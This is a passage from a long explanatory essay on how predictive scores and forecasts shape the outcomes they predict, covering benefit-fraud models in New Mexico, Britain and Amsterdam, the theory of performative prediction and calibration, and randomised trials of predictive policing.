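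Some messages also seemed to work better than others. In the top band, claimants disclosed work in 3.5% of claims without a message. The regression estimates imply that this rate was 12.7% after the warning about other unemployed people, 9.1% after the message about neighbours' honesty, 8.7% after the messages about checks, 6.1% after the threats of penalties and 4.4% after the reminder. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, and the reminder's effect was not statistically significant. The weak result for the reminder suggests that few people had simply forgotten their earnings, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that many had.

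None of the messages changed the penalties or the chance of getting caught, so in a best-response model, claimants who already knew both would have ignored the messages. The messages about checks and penalties may have worked by informing people or reminding them of the risk. The warning about other unemployed people seems to appeal to conscience, which the simplest models of gaming leave out.

Hauser and colleagues estimate that the messages led high-scoring claimants to disclose an extra $23,011 in three weeks, or about $4 per message shown to that group. They extrapolate this to as much as $400,000 a year, but warn that people may get used to the messages. Some may have done so already, because the state had used such pop-ups since May 2015. The estimate excludes claimants in the lower bands, whose disclosures may have fallen.

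### Wrong flags in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses predictions to choose which benefit claims to check. In June 2024, the Guardian reported that the department had wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people for possible housing benefit fraud or error over three years. About two-thirds of the claims that its software marked as high risk were legitimate. Many people therefore went through needless checks, but this doesn't show that the software predicted badly, because checking claims at random might have found even fewer errors per check.

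A separate model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can request an advance to cover their bills until the first regular payment, and they repay it later. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) traces the model to a wave of fraud after the department let people apply online instead of attending a meeting in person. The department suspected about 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million, and introduced the model in 2021. An employee reviews the requests with the highest scores and decides whether to pay.

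*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, gave the first figures on the model's results. Over three years, staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model flagged, which saved less than £5 million. Trendall calculates that these rejections made up fewer than 0.2% of requests. The department wouldn't tell him whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model.

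Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud than this. He put advances fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so fraud may not have fallen between those two years. But the original losses were about £65 million to £98 million a year, which is above the latest range even though the department now uses a wider definition. Fraud has therefore probably fallen since the online service opened, but it isn't clear from these figures how much of the fall is due to the model.

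A low number of rejections could mean that the model deterred fraudsters, that it missed them, or that other controls had already stopped them. The department could help distinguish between these explanations by checking a random sample of requests. Schofield wrote that the department had no programme of such checks for advances and that it inferred the level of fraud from its wider statistics.

According to Trendall, the department's own fairness assessment, published in July 2025, found that the model was more likely to refer applicants who weren't UK nationals, but staff rejected about the same share of referred requests from both groups. The similar rejection rates are some evidence that the model did not flag foreign applicants on weaker grounds, though staff may have shared any bias the model had. Even so, a larger share of foreign applicants had to wait for a review that cleared them.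 For example, if the model refers 10 in every 100 foreign applicants and 5 in every 100 British ones, and staff reject half of each, then 5 in every 100 foreign applicants wait for a review that clears them, compared with 2.5 in every 100 British applicants.

The model was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, but staff were less likely to judge those referrals correct. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department had enough data to analyse fully. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

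In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were correct, and how the results differed between groups. The minister Lilian Greenwood replied that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026). She gave none of the figures he asked for. Her answer is consistent with Schofield's account, because the advances model refers requests to an employee, who reviews them before anyone opens an investigation. The delay from that review may matter more to an applicant with no money for rent than what the department calls it.

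The department has since begun to test an AI model that selects claims already in payment for review, with staff making all the decisions, IBTimes UK reported in November (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). The selected cases go to Targeted Case Reviews, which can find that someone is getting too much, too little or the right amount (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). If the department trains the model on all of these results, it could use the model to look for underpayments as well as fraud.

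### Stopped child benefit and a Dutch trial

An agency can make similar mistakes without a learned score. In 2025, Britain's tax department, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country and not returned. Many had come home by a route that the records didn't cover, and they had to prove where they lived. HMRC had dropped a check against payroll records that could have shown that many of the parents were still working in Britain.

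The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reviewed the episode in June 2026. It thought HMRC was right to look for new ways to catch fraud but found that staffing problems had contributed to an error in the programme, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026).

The Netherlands had a much larger scandal, in which its tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Amsterdam nevertheless tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, to select which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the attempt in 2025. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the city reweighted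 the training data.

When Amsterdam tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, the bias reappeared in the other direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications with something wrong, and the city abandoned it. The correction had worked on past investigations but not on new applicants, which is a reason to test a fraud score on live cases before anyone loses money because of it.

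### Who adapts, who discloses and who gives up

Some evidence suggests that fraudsters adapt to changes in the checks, but there is very little on how they adapt to scores. The surge in fraudulent advances after Britain dropped the face-to-face meeting suggests that people took advantage of the easier process. To find out whether fraudsters also learn to avoid a model, researchers would want to know which features it uses and whether those features become less predictive once it is in use. A fall in the share of flags that prove correct would not be enough evidence, because it could also result from a change in who applies or in how strictly staff review claims.

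Agencies keep most of this information confidential. When the DWP published an official transparency record for its advances model, it blacked out 17 fields, including details of what data the model uses and how the department collects and shares it, arguing that the information could help people commit fraud. That may be true, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking whether fraudsters have adapted anyway. A spokesperson told Trendall that the model was "three times better at identifying fraud risk", but did not say what it was being compared with.

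The evidence that claimants disclose more is stronger, because New Mexico assigned its messages at random. But it shows how people respond to a warning, not to a score. Claimants didn't know their scores, and everyone in the message group got a message regardless of score. The experiment therefore supports using warnings more than it supports using scores to target them. A pop-up costs almost nothing, so the state could show one to everyone who reports no earnings, unless the warnings discourage honest claimants.

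Hardly anyone has measured whether fraud scores make eligible people give up their claims. They plausibly do, since many people fail to claim benefits even when no one accuses them of fraud. In *Barriers to Benefits*, McQuillan and Moore (2026) sent letters about unemployment insurance to some of 50,000 Americans who had probably lost their jobs. The letters led more people to apply for and receive the benefit, especially among low-wage workers. If a letter can prompt people to apply, a warning about seized wages or a demand for documents might deter some. But the experiment tested information about the benefit, and a threat could have a larger or smaller effect.

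Reviews can also be hard on people who keep claiming. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that the department repeatedly reviewed one woman's claim, although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. One account can't show how often this happens, or how many people in her position stop claiming.

The New Mexico experiment could have provided better evidence, but its published results cover disclosure in submitted claims, so they wouldn't show whether the messages led some people to stop claiming. Because the state assigned the messages at random, it could compare how many weeks people in each group went on claiming. If the message group stopped sooner, the state could then check wage records to see whether those people had found work.

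Without a comparison like this, an agency can easily count lost claimants as a success. An honest applicant who gives up because they can't find a document looks much the same in its records as a fraudster who was scared off, and either withdrawal saves the agency money. If the agency also labels abandoned claims as fraud when it retrains its model, people who resemble the honest applicant will get higher scores the next time.

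## How a forecast changes the outcome it predicts

When an agency retrains a fraud score on claims that the score has already affected, the new score depends partly on the old one's predictions. Economists and sociologists argued about a simpler version of this problem long before machine learning. They asked whether a forecaster can announce one number to everybody and still be right after people react to it.

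### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Because he worried about authoritative forecasts, Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never reliably forecast the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that he saw this as a basic difference between social and natural events, since a storm takes the same path whether or not anyone forecasts it.

The American sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite danger in 1948, when he coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, he illustrated it with an invented bank run. Depositors at a sound bank hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They all rush to withdraw their money, which no bank can pay out at once, so the bank fails. Anyone who looks only at the outcome will think the rumour was accurate.

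Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied to the pessimists by separating private forecasts, which nobody hears, from public ones. Let p be the public forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it. The forecast is right if

p = R(p).

The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon made a similar argument about elections in the same year. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but she loses half a point for each point a forecast puts her above 50%, because voters rally to the underdog. If a pollster publishes 60%, she will get 55%, but if he publishes 56.7%, his forecast will be correct.

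If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will be right. This can be seen on a square graph with the forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the resulting outcome up the side, on the same scale. The curve R, which plots the outcome of each forecast, runs from the left edge to the right edge. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks every point where forecast and outcome are equal. Because R has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at least once, and the forecast at that point is right.

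To know which number to announce, the forecaster would need to know the whole curve, including how far people will believe her, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

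There can also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If all depositors are trackers who believe the forecaster, a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money comes true, and so does a forecast that nobody will. The forecaster would be perfectly accurate either way, but her choice of forecast would determine whether the bank survived.

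### Three reactions to the same warning

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can try to find the right number by trial and error. Suppose a health office announces each week the share p of local schools it expects to have a flu outbreak, using the share it saw the week before. Schools and parents take more care when p is higher. The table shows what the office would announce under three possible reactions if each week's outbreaks depended only on that week's forecast.

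| Week | Outbreak rate is 0.8 − 0.6p | Outbreak rate is 1 − 1.2p, but never below 0 | Outbreak rate is 0.8 if p is at most 0.5, and 0.2 if it is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

With the mildest reaction, the forecasts settle at 0.5, which is correct because announcing 0.5 produces a rate of 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Each forecast falls on the opposite side of 0.5 from the previous one and is 0.6 times as far away. The office doesn't need to find out how many people believe its forecasts. If only half as many people reacted, making the rate 0.8 − 0.3p, the same procedure would settle at about 0.62.

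When the rate is 1 − 1.2p, an accurate forecast also exists, at about 0.455. But each error is now 1.2 times as large as the last, so the forecasts swing further from that value each time. By week 14, the office announces that no school will have an outbreak, so nobody takes precautions and every school has an outbreak. From then on, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1.

The office could prevent this by moving only halfway from last week's forecast to last week's rate. It would then announce 0.5, 0.45, 0.455 and then 0.4545, which is almost exactly right. Halving the step works because people's reaction is self-defeating, which had made the office overshoot. If the reaction were self-fulfilling and equally strong, each miss would push the next forecast further in the same direction, and smaller steps would only slow the drift.

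In the last column, people act only when the forecast exceeds 0.5, so no single forecast is accurate. Any forecast up to 0.5 leads to an outbreak rate of 0.8, and any higher forecast leads to a rate of 0.2. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so Grunberg and Modigliani's argument doesn't apply. But the office could toss a coin each week to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51. The average forecast and the average outbreak rate would then both be 0.5.

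The individual forecasts would still be badly wrong. In weeks with a forecast of 49%, 80% of schools would have an outbreak, and in weeks with a forecast of 51%, only 20% would. The forecasts would look calibrated only to someone who treats 49% and 51% as the same number. A head teacher who noticed the pattern could predict outbreaks much better than the office.

Jumps like this are common where institutions act on scores, because a threshold creates one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of success is below a cut-off. Near the cut-off, a tiny change in the forecast can determine whether a pupil gets this help, and so make a large difference to the outcome.

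### Stable models and optimal models

A health office that announces one number can adjust only that number, but a model makes a different prediction for each person, and people may change their features as well as their outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues therefore write θ for the model's parameters, all the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the population of features and labels that appears once the decision-maker uses model θ. The *distribution map* is the rule that links each model to the population it produces. Gaming is one reason the population might change.

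They measure error with a loss ℓ(z; θ), the penalty for the model's prediction about a person whose features and label are z. A common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the population that it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if retraining on the population it produces gives the same model. In symbols, θ is stable if no other model θ′ has a lower average of ℓ(z; θ′) over people drawn from D(θ). This comparison keeps the population fixed at D(θ), although using θ′ would change it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that for a forecast of a single probability, stability reduces to the old condition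 p = R(p) if the loss function rewards only honest probabilities.

Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. The same arithmetic applies to a job centre that predicts which clients will find work within six months. Half the clients are in group A and half in group B. Without predictions, 55% of group A and 45% of group B would find work. The model predicts a chance of 0.5 + θ for everyone in A and 0.5 − θ for everyone in B. Advisers spend more time on people with higher predicted chances, which raises the true chance in A by 0.4θ and lowers it in B by the same amount.

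| Model | Prediction for A and B | Share who find work | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old records (θ = 0.05) | 55% and 45% | 57% and 43% | 0.2455 |
| Stable (θ ≈ 0.083) | 58.3% and 41.7% | 58.3% and 41.7% | 0.2431 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.25) | 75% and 25% | 65% and 35% | 0.2375 |

If the centre keeps retraining, it moves from the model in the top row to the stable model. The optimal model has a lower error than the stable one, even though its predictions are wrong by ten points for both groups. Its predictions exaggerate the difference between the groups, and when advisers act on them, outcomes within each group become more predictable.

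An institution can easily check whether its predictive model is stable by collecting data while using the model, retraining it, and seeing whether it changes. But this check doesn't show whether another model would do better on the different population that would result from using it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while a stable model is in use never give a reason to change it.

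An institution can reduce performative risk by *learning*, which means fitting the current population better, or by *steering*, which means changing the population so that it is easier to predict. On data collected while the stable model was in use, the job centre's optimal model would have an error of about 0.271, compared with 0.243 for the stable model. An analyst who compared the two on these records would therefore reject the optimal model, even though deploying it would steer the population enough to lower its error to 0.2375.

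He might be right to reject it for other reasons. The gap between the groups was 10 points before the centre used predictions. It grows to about 17 points under the stable model and 30 under the optimal one, while error falls by only about 2%. The optimal model is optimal only for the chosen loss. If the centre cares about how many people in group B find work, it has to include that in the loss or limit how advisers use the predictions.

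### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model, whatever model it starts from, if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the population's *sensitivity*, or how far the population moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the least amount of shifting, averaged over everyone, that would turn the records before the change into the records after it.

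The other two symbols, γ and β, describe the loss. The curvature, γ, is how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best one. When the curvature is high, a small change in the data changes the best model only slightly. The symbol β measures how strongly a change in someone's record can alter that person's effect on the model during training. A smoother loss has a lower β.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error on a single forecast, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. This matches the school example, where the forecasts settled when the outbreak rate was 0.8 − 0.6p (sensitivity 0.6) but not when it was 1 − 1.2p (sensitivity 1.2). A reaction that jumps at a threshold has no finite sensitivity, so it can't meet the condition.

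The condition guarantees convergence, but some models converge without meeting it. Perdomo and colleagues show that the guarantee disappears if any part of the condition is missing. For instance, a loss that is linear in θ has no curvature, so the best model always lies at one end of the permitted range. Retraining can then jump back and forth between the two ends even if the population hardly reacts.

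They also prove that a stable model and an optimal one can't be further apart than

2Lε / γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change when a person's record changes by one unit. If people react weakly, ε is small, and an institution that keeps retraining will end up with a nearly optimal model. If they react strongly, the bound allows a wide gap. In the job centre, ε is 0.4, and the optimal θ is three times the stable one.

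An institution can't work out ε from its training data. It has to see how the population changes when the model changes, and a small change in the model may not reveal a threshold that a larger one would cross. The institution can check whether the model's parameters change less with each round of retraining, but people's circumstances also change for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Calibrated forecasts that say almost nothing

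In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo returned to Morgenstern's question for cases where a forecast changes outcomes but not features. For example, a school's prediction may lead to extra teaching, but it can't change a pupil's past grades. He showed that forecasters can find calibrated forecasts efficiently in these cases, however the outcome depends on the forecast, even if a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump.

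His standard is stricter than being right on average. He requires forecasts to pass a set of checks, each of which is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and forecast p. With y as the outcome, a forecast passes a check if the average of

c(x, p) × (y − p)

is close to zero. If c is always 1, the check compares the average forecast with the average outcome, which is all that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked for. If c is 1 for women and 0 for men, it makes the same comparison among women only. Other checks look at people with high forecasts or low ones. Forecasts that pass a rich set of such checks are called *multicalibrated*.

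The method makes forecasts one at a time and records each outcome. One algorithm that works, published by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in 2005, compares each new person with earlier people who had similar features. For any candidate forecast, it calculates whether similar forecasts for similar people have been too low or too high. It then chooses the forecast at which these past errors cancel out. If even forecasts near 1 have been too low, it chooses 1, and if even forecasts near 0 have been too high, it chooses 0.

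In the school example with a threshold, forecasts just below 0.5 have been too low and forecasts just above it too high. The algorithm therefore keeps choosing values close to 0.5, some on each side, even though it isn't given the threshold at which people react. It would pass the checks even if an opponent saw each forecast and then picked the outcome to make the forecaster fail them, so it needs no assumptions about how people react.

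After n people, the forecaster can stop updating and, for each new person, pick at random one of the n rules she has used. The error on each check shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many people. With ten checks and 100,000 people, Perdomo's bound guarantees with 95% confidence that no check is off by more than about four percentage points. Once she stops updating, the guarantee holds only while people keep reacting in the same way.

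The random choice could be hard to defend in a system that allocates restrictions. Two people with identical records might get forecasts of 49% and 51%, and an official could not point to any difference between them to explain why only one had to quarantine.

Perdomo proves that forecasts calibrated against enough checks are performatively stable, meaning that no rule from a chosen comparison set would have done better on the same data. These forecasts can still be far from optimal. He also describes an event that happens with probability p + 0.01 if the announced forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but each is off by only 0.01.

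A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it will pass every calibration check that can't sharply separate the two. The event then happens about half the time, and her average squared error is about 0.25, which is close to the highest error she could get from any forecast. It is also the variance of a coin toss, so her forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If she announces 0 instead, the event happens only 1% of the time. That forecast is miscalibrated by one percentage point, but its average squared error is 0.01, a twenty-fifth of the calibrated forecast's.

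Announcing 1 would also give an error of 0.01, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is a bank failure, a forecaster who only wants to minimize error has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank. This example is extreme because few events depend so heavily on the forecast. Announcing that there is no flu, for instance, won't eliminate it. But the example shows that calibration alone isn't enough evidence that a forecast is useful. If an auditor finds that half of the people given a 50% risk had the predicted outcome, she can't tell whether those outcomes were already hard to predict or became so because of the forecasts.

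### Looser assumptions and very little field data

Researchers have since relaxed many of the 2020 model's assumptions, and Kehrenberg and colleagues review this work in their 2026 survey. The original model assumes that the population depends only on the predictive model now in use and has finished reacting to it by the time anyone retrains it. Drivers may adapt to a navigation service within hours, but loan applicants can take years to learn what a bank rewards. Later versions therefore let the population also depend on its own previous state. In one, only a fraction of people respond in each period, and the rest stay as they were.

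The original framework assumes that people react to a model's parameters, θ, so two models that make identical predictions could produce different populations. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes instead that the population depends on the model's predictions. This makes the results on retraining more useful for neural networks, because their loss is rarely convex in the parameters but often convex in the predictions.

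Some researchers drop the requirement that the loss be curved in the right way. Retraining then leads only to an approximately stable model, which small adjustments would barely improve on the data that results from its use. Other versions include several institutions, such as banks competing for the same customers, and in some of these repeated updating becomes chaotic. Kehrenberg and colleagues think researchers have neglected a realistic case in which people have only a vague idea of the model, and they found no conclusive solution to it. The Kenyan participants who had to guess at a hidden rule were in this position.

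To find an optimal model, an institution usually needs to estimate the distribution map. It can try a range of models, record how the population responds to each, fit a formula to the responses, and choose the model with the best predicted performance. This adds a source of error, because the formula may be wrong for untried models.

Researchers have tested very little of this theory on real populations. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a population responded to a series of deployed models. Collecting one would be slow and expensive, and it could be unethical if some of the models treated people badly. It would also cover only the models that someone had deployed. Most experiments therefore start with real records and simulate people's reactions with a formula. Perdomo and colleagues did this with credit records, assuming that borrowers changed their features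 exactly as a best-response model predicts. Such tests can confirm that an algorithm works as proved when the theorem's conditions hold, but they can't show that real people's reactions meet those conditions.

The evidence is somewhat better when a prediction affects outcomes but not features, because the institution then only needs to learn how the prediction changes the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues point to a study of Wisconsin's public schools as one of the few with real data. But if a school always gives the same forecast to pupils with the same features, it can't learn from its ordinary records how those pupils would have done with a different forecast. It could learn this by varying the forecasts, for example by withholding them from some randomly chosen pupils.

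Björkegren and colleagues' experiment in Kenya came closer than most to measuring a distribution map, because it varied the rule at random. But the rule predicted traits such as income and intelligence, which a week of extra calls would not change. To learn how much a risk score changes the outcome it predicts, researchers would need a longer experiment with consequences for people's lives.

Kehrenberg and colleagues also doubt that these methods are needed for every forecast that influences people. A navigation service can offer drivers several routes and let them spread out. An election forecaster could try to model how voters will react to a forecast and publish a figure that allows for their reaction, which Simon showed is possible. Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against this because they think an election forecast should be simple enough to audit and should not try to manipulate voters.

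## Predictive policing and the responses to it

Field data on how people react to forecasts are scarce, but police forces have let researchers test crime forecasts in randomised trials. These trials test forecasts of where and when crimes will happen, usually within an area about the size of a city block. Police send patrols to the areas with high scores. Other forecasts predict who will shoot someone or get shot, and people with high scores may receive a warning, be put under surveillance or be offered help. Mistakes in forecasts about people can be more serious, because police may visit an innocent person's home rather than just waste an hour on patrol.

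### Trials of forecasts about places

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested an algorithm that borrows from earthquake forecasting. It assumes that each crime makes another one nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. For a box n, 150 metres on each side, the expected rate of crime at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

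where μₙ is the box's usual crime rate and the sum runs over past crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades. A box can therefore rank high because it always has burglaries or because it had two last week.

The researchers first measured accuracy on days when officers did not use the forecasts. The algorithm and a police crime analyst each picked 20 boxes per shift in each police area. The table shows the share of crimes that happened inside the boxes.

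| Police area | Analyst | Algorithm | Boxes picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, England | 6.8% | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, England | 4.0% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Division, Los Angeles | 2.1% | 4.7% | 1.0% |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts, though it missed more than 90%. In Los Angeles, about one in a hundred of the boxes it chose had a crime during the shift. Most small boxes have no crime on most days, so a fair test has to compare the forecasts with another way of choosing boxes. Such a comparison is also needed to judge the forecasts in a 2023 analysis cited by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, where about 23,600 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, almost never matched a reported crime.

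Mohler and colleagues then ran a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions over a combined 510 days. Each day, officers were randomly assigned either the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and nobody told the officers that there were two kinds. Officers spent whatever free time they had in the boxes marked on the map.

On days when officers were given the algorithm's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer burglary or car crime in the division. At average patrol levels, this amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes per division each week, or 7.4% of the 58 expected without these patrols. The estimate for the analyst's map was about half as large and not statistically significant.

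The 7.4% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers randomised which map officers used each day, not how long they spent in the boxes. Days with many burglaries also bring many calls, which leave officers less time in the boxes. Some of the link between patrols and crime could therefore come from crime reducing patrols. Comparing the randomly assigned days avoids this problem and shows hardly any difference. In Foothill Division, the police recorded 346 crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. The trial was probably too small for this comparison to detect the difference that the other calculation estimated, which was a few crimes a week. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, and three more sat on its advisory board.

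In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared ways for officers to use crime forecasts. Every day, the commercial program HunchLab picked three 500-foot squares in each participating police district. The researchers randomly divided 20 districts into four equal groups. One group policed as usual without the forecasts. In the second, officers were told about the squares at roll-call. The other two groups also assigned a dedicated car to the squares. One used a marked car, and the other used an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes.

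The table shows how property crime compared with that in the control districts over three months in the summer of 2015. It covers the forecast squares and the squares next to them, because officers had to drive through neighbouring blocks to patrol any one block.

| What officers did | Estimated difference in property crime | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the forecast at roll-call | +11% | −57% to +175% |
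| Patrolled in an unmarked car | +13% | −57% to +184% |
| Patrolled in a marked car | −31% | −73% to +78% |

People usually quote the 31% reduction, but the data are also compatible with a large increase. The forecast areas in the five control districts had only 68 property crimes in three months, so a reduction of this size would be about 21 crimes. A second phase, on violent crime, had only 24 crimes in the control areas. The estimates for all three kinds of patrol were increases, of 4% to 56%, but none was statistically significant. The trial was too small to show that marked cars work or that the other methods don't.

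The later trial, in Pittsburgh, got more evidence from a single city by switching patrols on and off. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, split each of the city's six police zones in half. Every week for a year, officers received forecasts for only one half of each zone, and the halves then swapped. The researchers withheld the forecasts for the other half so they could see what happened in similar places without extra patrols.

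Half the forecasts were for chronic hot spots, which a simple 12-month average identified best. The rest were for temporary flare-ups, which a small neural network identified better. Hot spots with patrols had 24 fewer homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults than those without, a statistically significant drop of 25.3%. The patrolled hot spots received an average of about 35 minutes of patrol a day.

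In Pittsburgh, foot patrols were associated with less violent crime, but car patrols were not. Officers chose whether to walk or drive, so the trial is better evidence for patrolling forecast hot spots than for doing it on foot. The trial compared forecast patrols with few patrols, so it also doesn't show how much the forecasts improved on an ordinary crime map. In Shreveport, Louisiana, where the police built their own model, the R Street Institute reports that a randomised evaluation found no meaningful drop in property crime.

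### Whether crime moves elsewhere

Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no sign that offenders simply moved to nearby areas, which would have left the patrols with little effect. Violent crime was 8.6% lower in the squares next to patrolled hot spots than in those next to unpatrolled ones, which is weak evidence that the benefit had spread.

Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies with 78 tests of extra policing in high-crime places. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. Where researchers measured crime nearby, it was more likely to fall than to rise. Because the review covers hot spots in general, it is stronger evidence for sending patrols to them than for any method of forecasting them. Only 27 of the studies were randomised, and these found smaller effects on average. Braga and colleagues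 also mention recent studies that found no effect, an increase in crime or modest displacement.

In a study cited by Ratcliffe and colleagues, however, researchers asked more than 130 offenders what they would do if two police cars drove past within a short time. Sixty-three per cent said they would offend later or somewhere else, and 23% said they would abandon the idea until at least the next day.

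Both findings may be right. Offenders who mean to try elsewhere may not find a suitable target, or may lose their nerve. But they may also travel beyond the adjacent squares, and a study of only those squares won't count their crimes. Pittsburgh had 1,461 serious violent crimes during the trial year. If all 24 missing crimes had moved to random places across the city, they would have raised the count elsewhere by less than 2%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. So there is good evidence that crime doesn't increase next to patrolled hot spots, but much weaker evidence that none of it moves.

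Offenders might also delay crimes until the police leave. In Philadelphia, the police withdrew the extra cars after eight hours, and crime could have risen in the next shift. Property crime in that shift instead appeared to be about 40% lower in the areas where marked cars had been, but this estimate is also too imprecise to rely on.

### What offenders could know

None of these trials showed the forecasts to the public. Mohler and colleagues describe an offender who sees an officer near his home, decides to lie low, comes out a few hours later and sees another one. He reacts to the patrol, and would presumably react the same way if the officer had picked the street at random. The forecast matters because it puts the officer where offenders are more likely to be.

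This is very different from strategic classification, in which people study the rule and change their features. An offender who knew the map could easily avoid the boxes, because they covered only about 1% of the area in Southwest Los Angeles and less elsewhere. The trials therefore show how well forecasts work when offenders don't know them.

Offenders might work out which places the map marks by watching the patrols. The algorithm's boxes would have been easier to learn than the analyst's, because 97% of them were in the same place the next day and 62% a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. In Philadelphia, officers suspected that residents had come to recognise the unmarked cars, which kept driving round the same few streets. HunchLab's developers had already added some randomness to its choices there, though this was because officers in another city had found it boring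 to return to the same block. Experiments with unpredictable police checkpoints test more directly whether offenders learn a pattern.

If patrols deter crime, the forecasts should become less accurate when police act on them. In Southwest Los Angeles, 4.7% of crimes occurred inside the algorithm's boxes on days when patrols were not directed there, compared with 3.9% on days when they were. The difference is in the expected direction, but it amounts to only eight crimes and could be due to chance.

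### How patrols can create their own evidence

A patrol may also find crimes that nobody would otherwise have recorded. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the police records start at 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Each day, the only patrol goes to the district with the higher record, finds one crime and records it. Nobody records anything in the other district. After 100 days, the records stand at 111 and 10, so an initial difference of one crime has made one district appear to have about eleven times as much crime as the other.

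The forecast would look accurate because the patrol would find a crime every day, as predicted. Retraining would not help, because the new data would come only from the district where the model already sends the patrol.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a less extreme rule, under which the patrol chooses a district at random, with probability proportional to the district's recorded crimes. They compared this to drawing a ball from an urn that has one ball for every recorded crime, coloured by district. If the ball is red, the patrol goes to the red district, and if it finds a crime there, another red ball goes into the urn.

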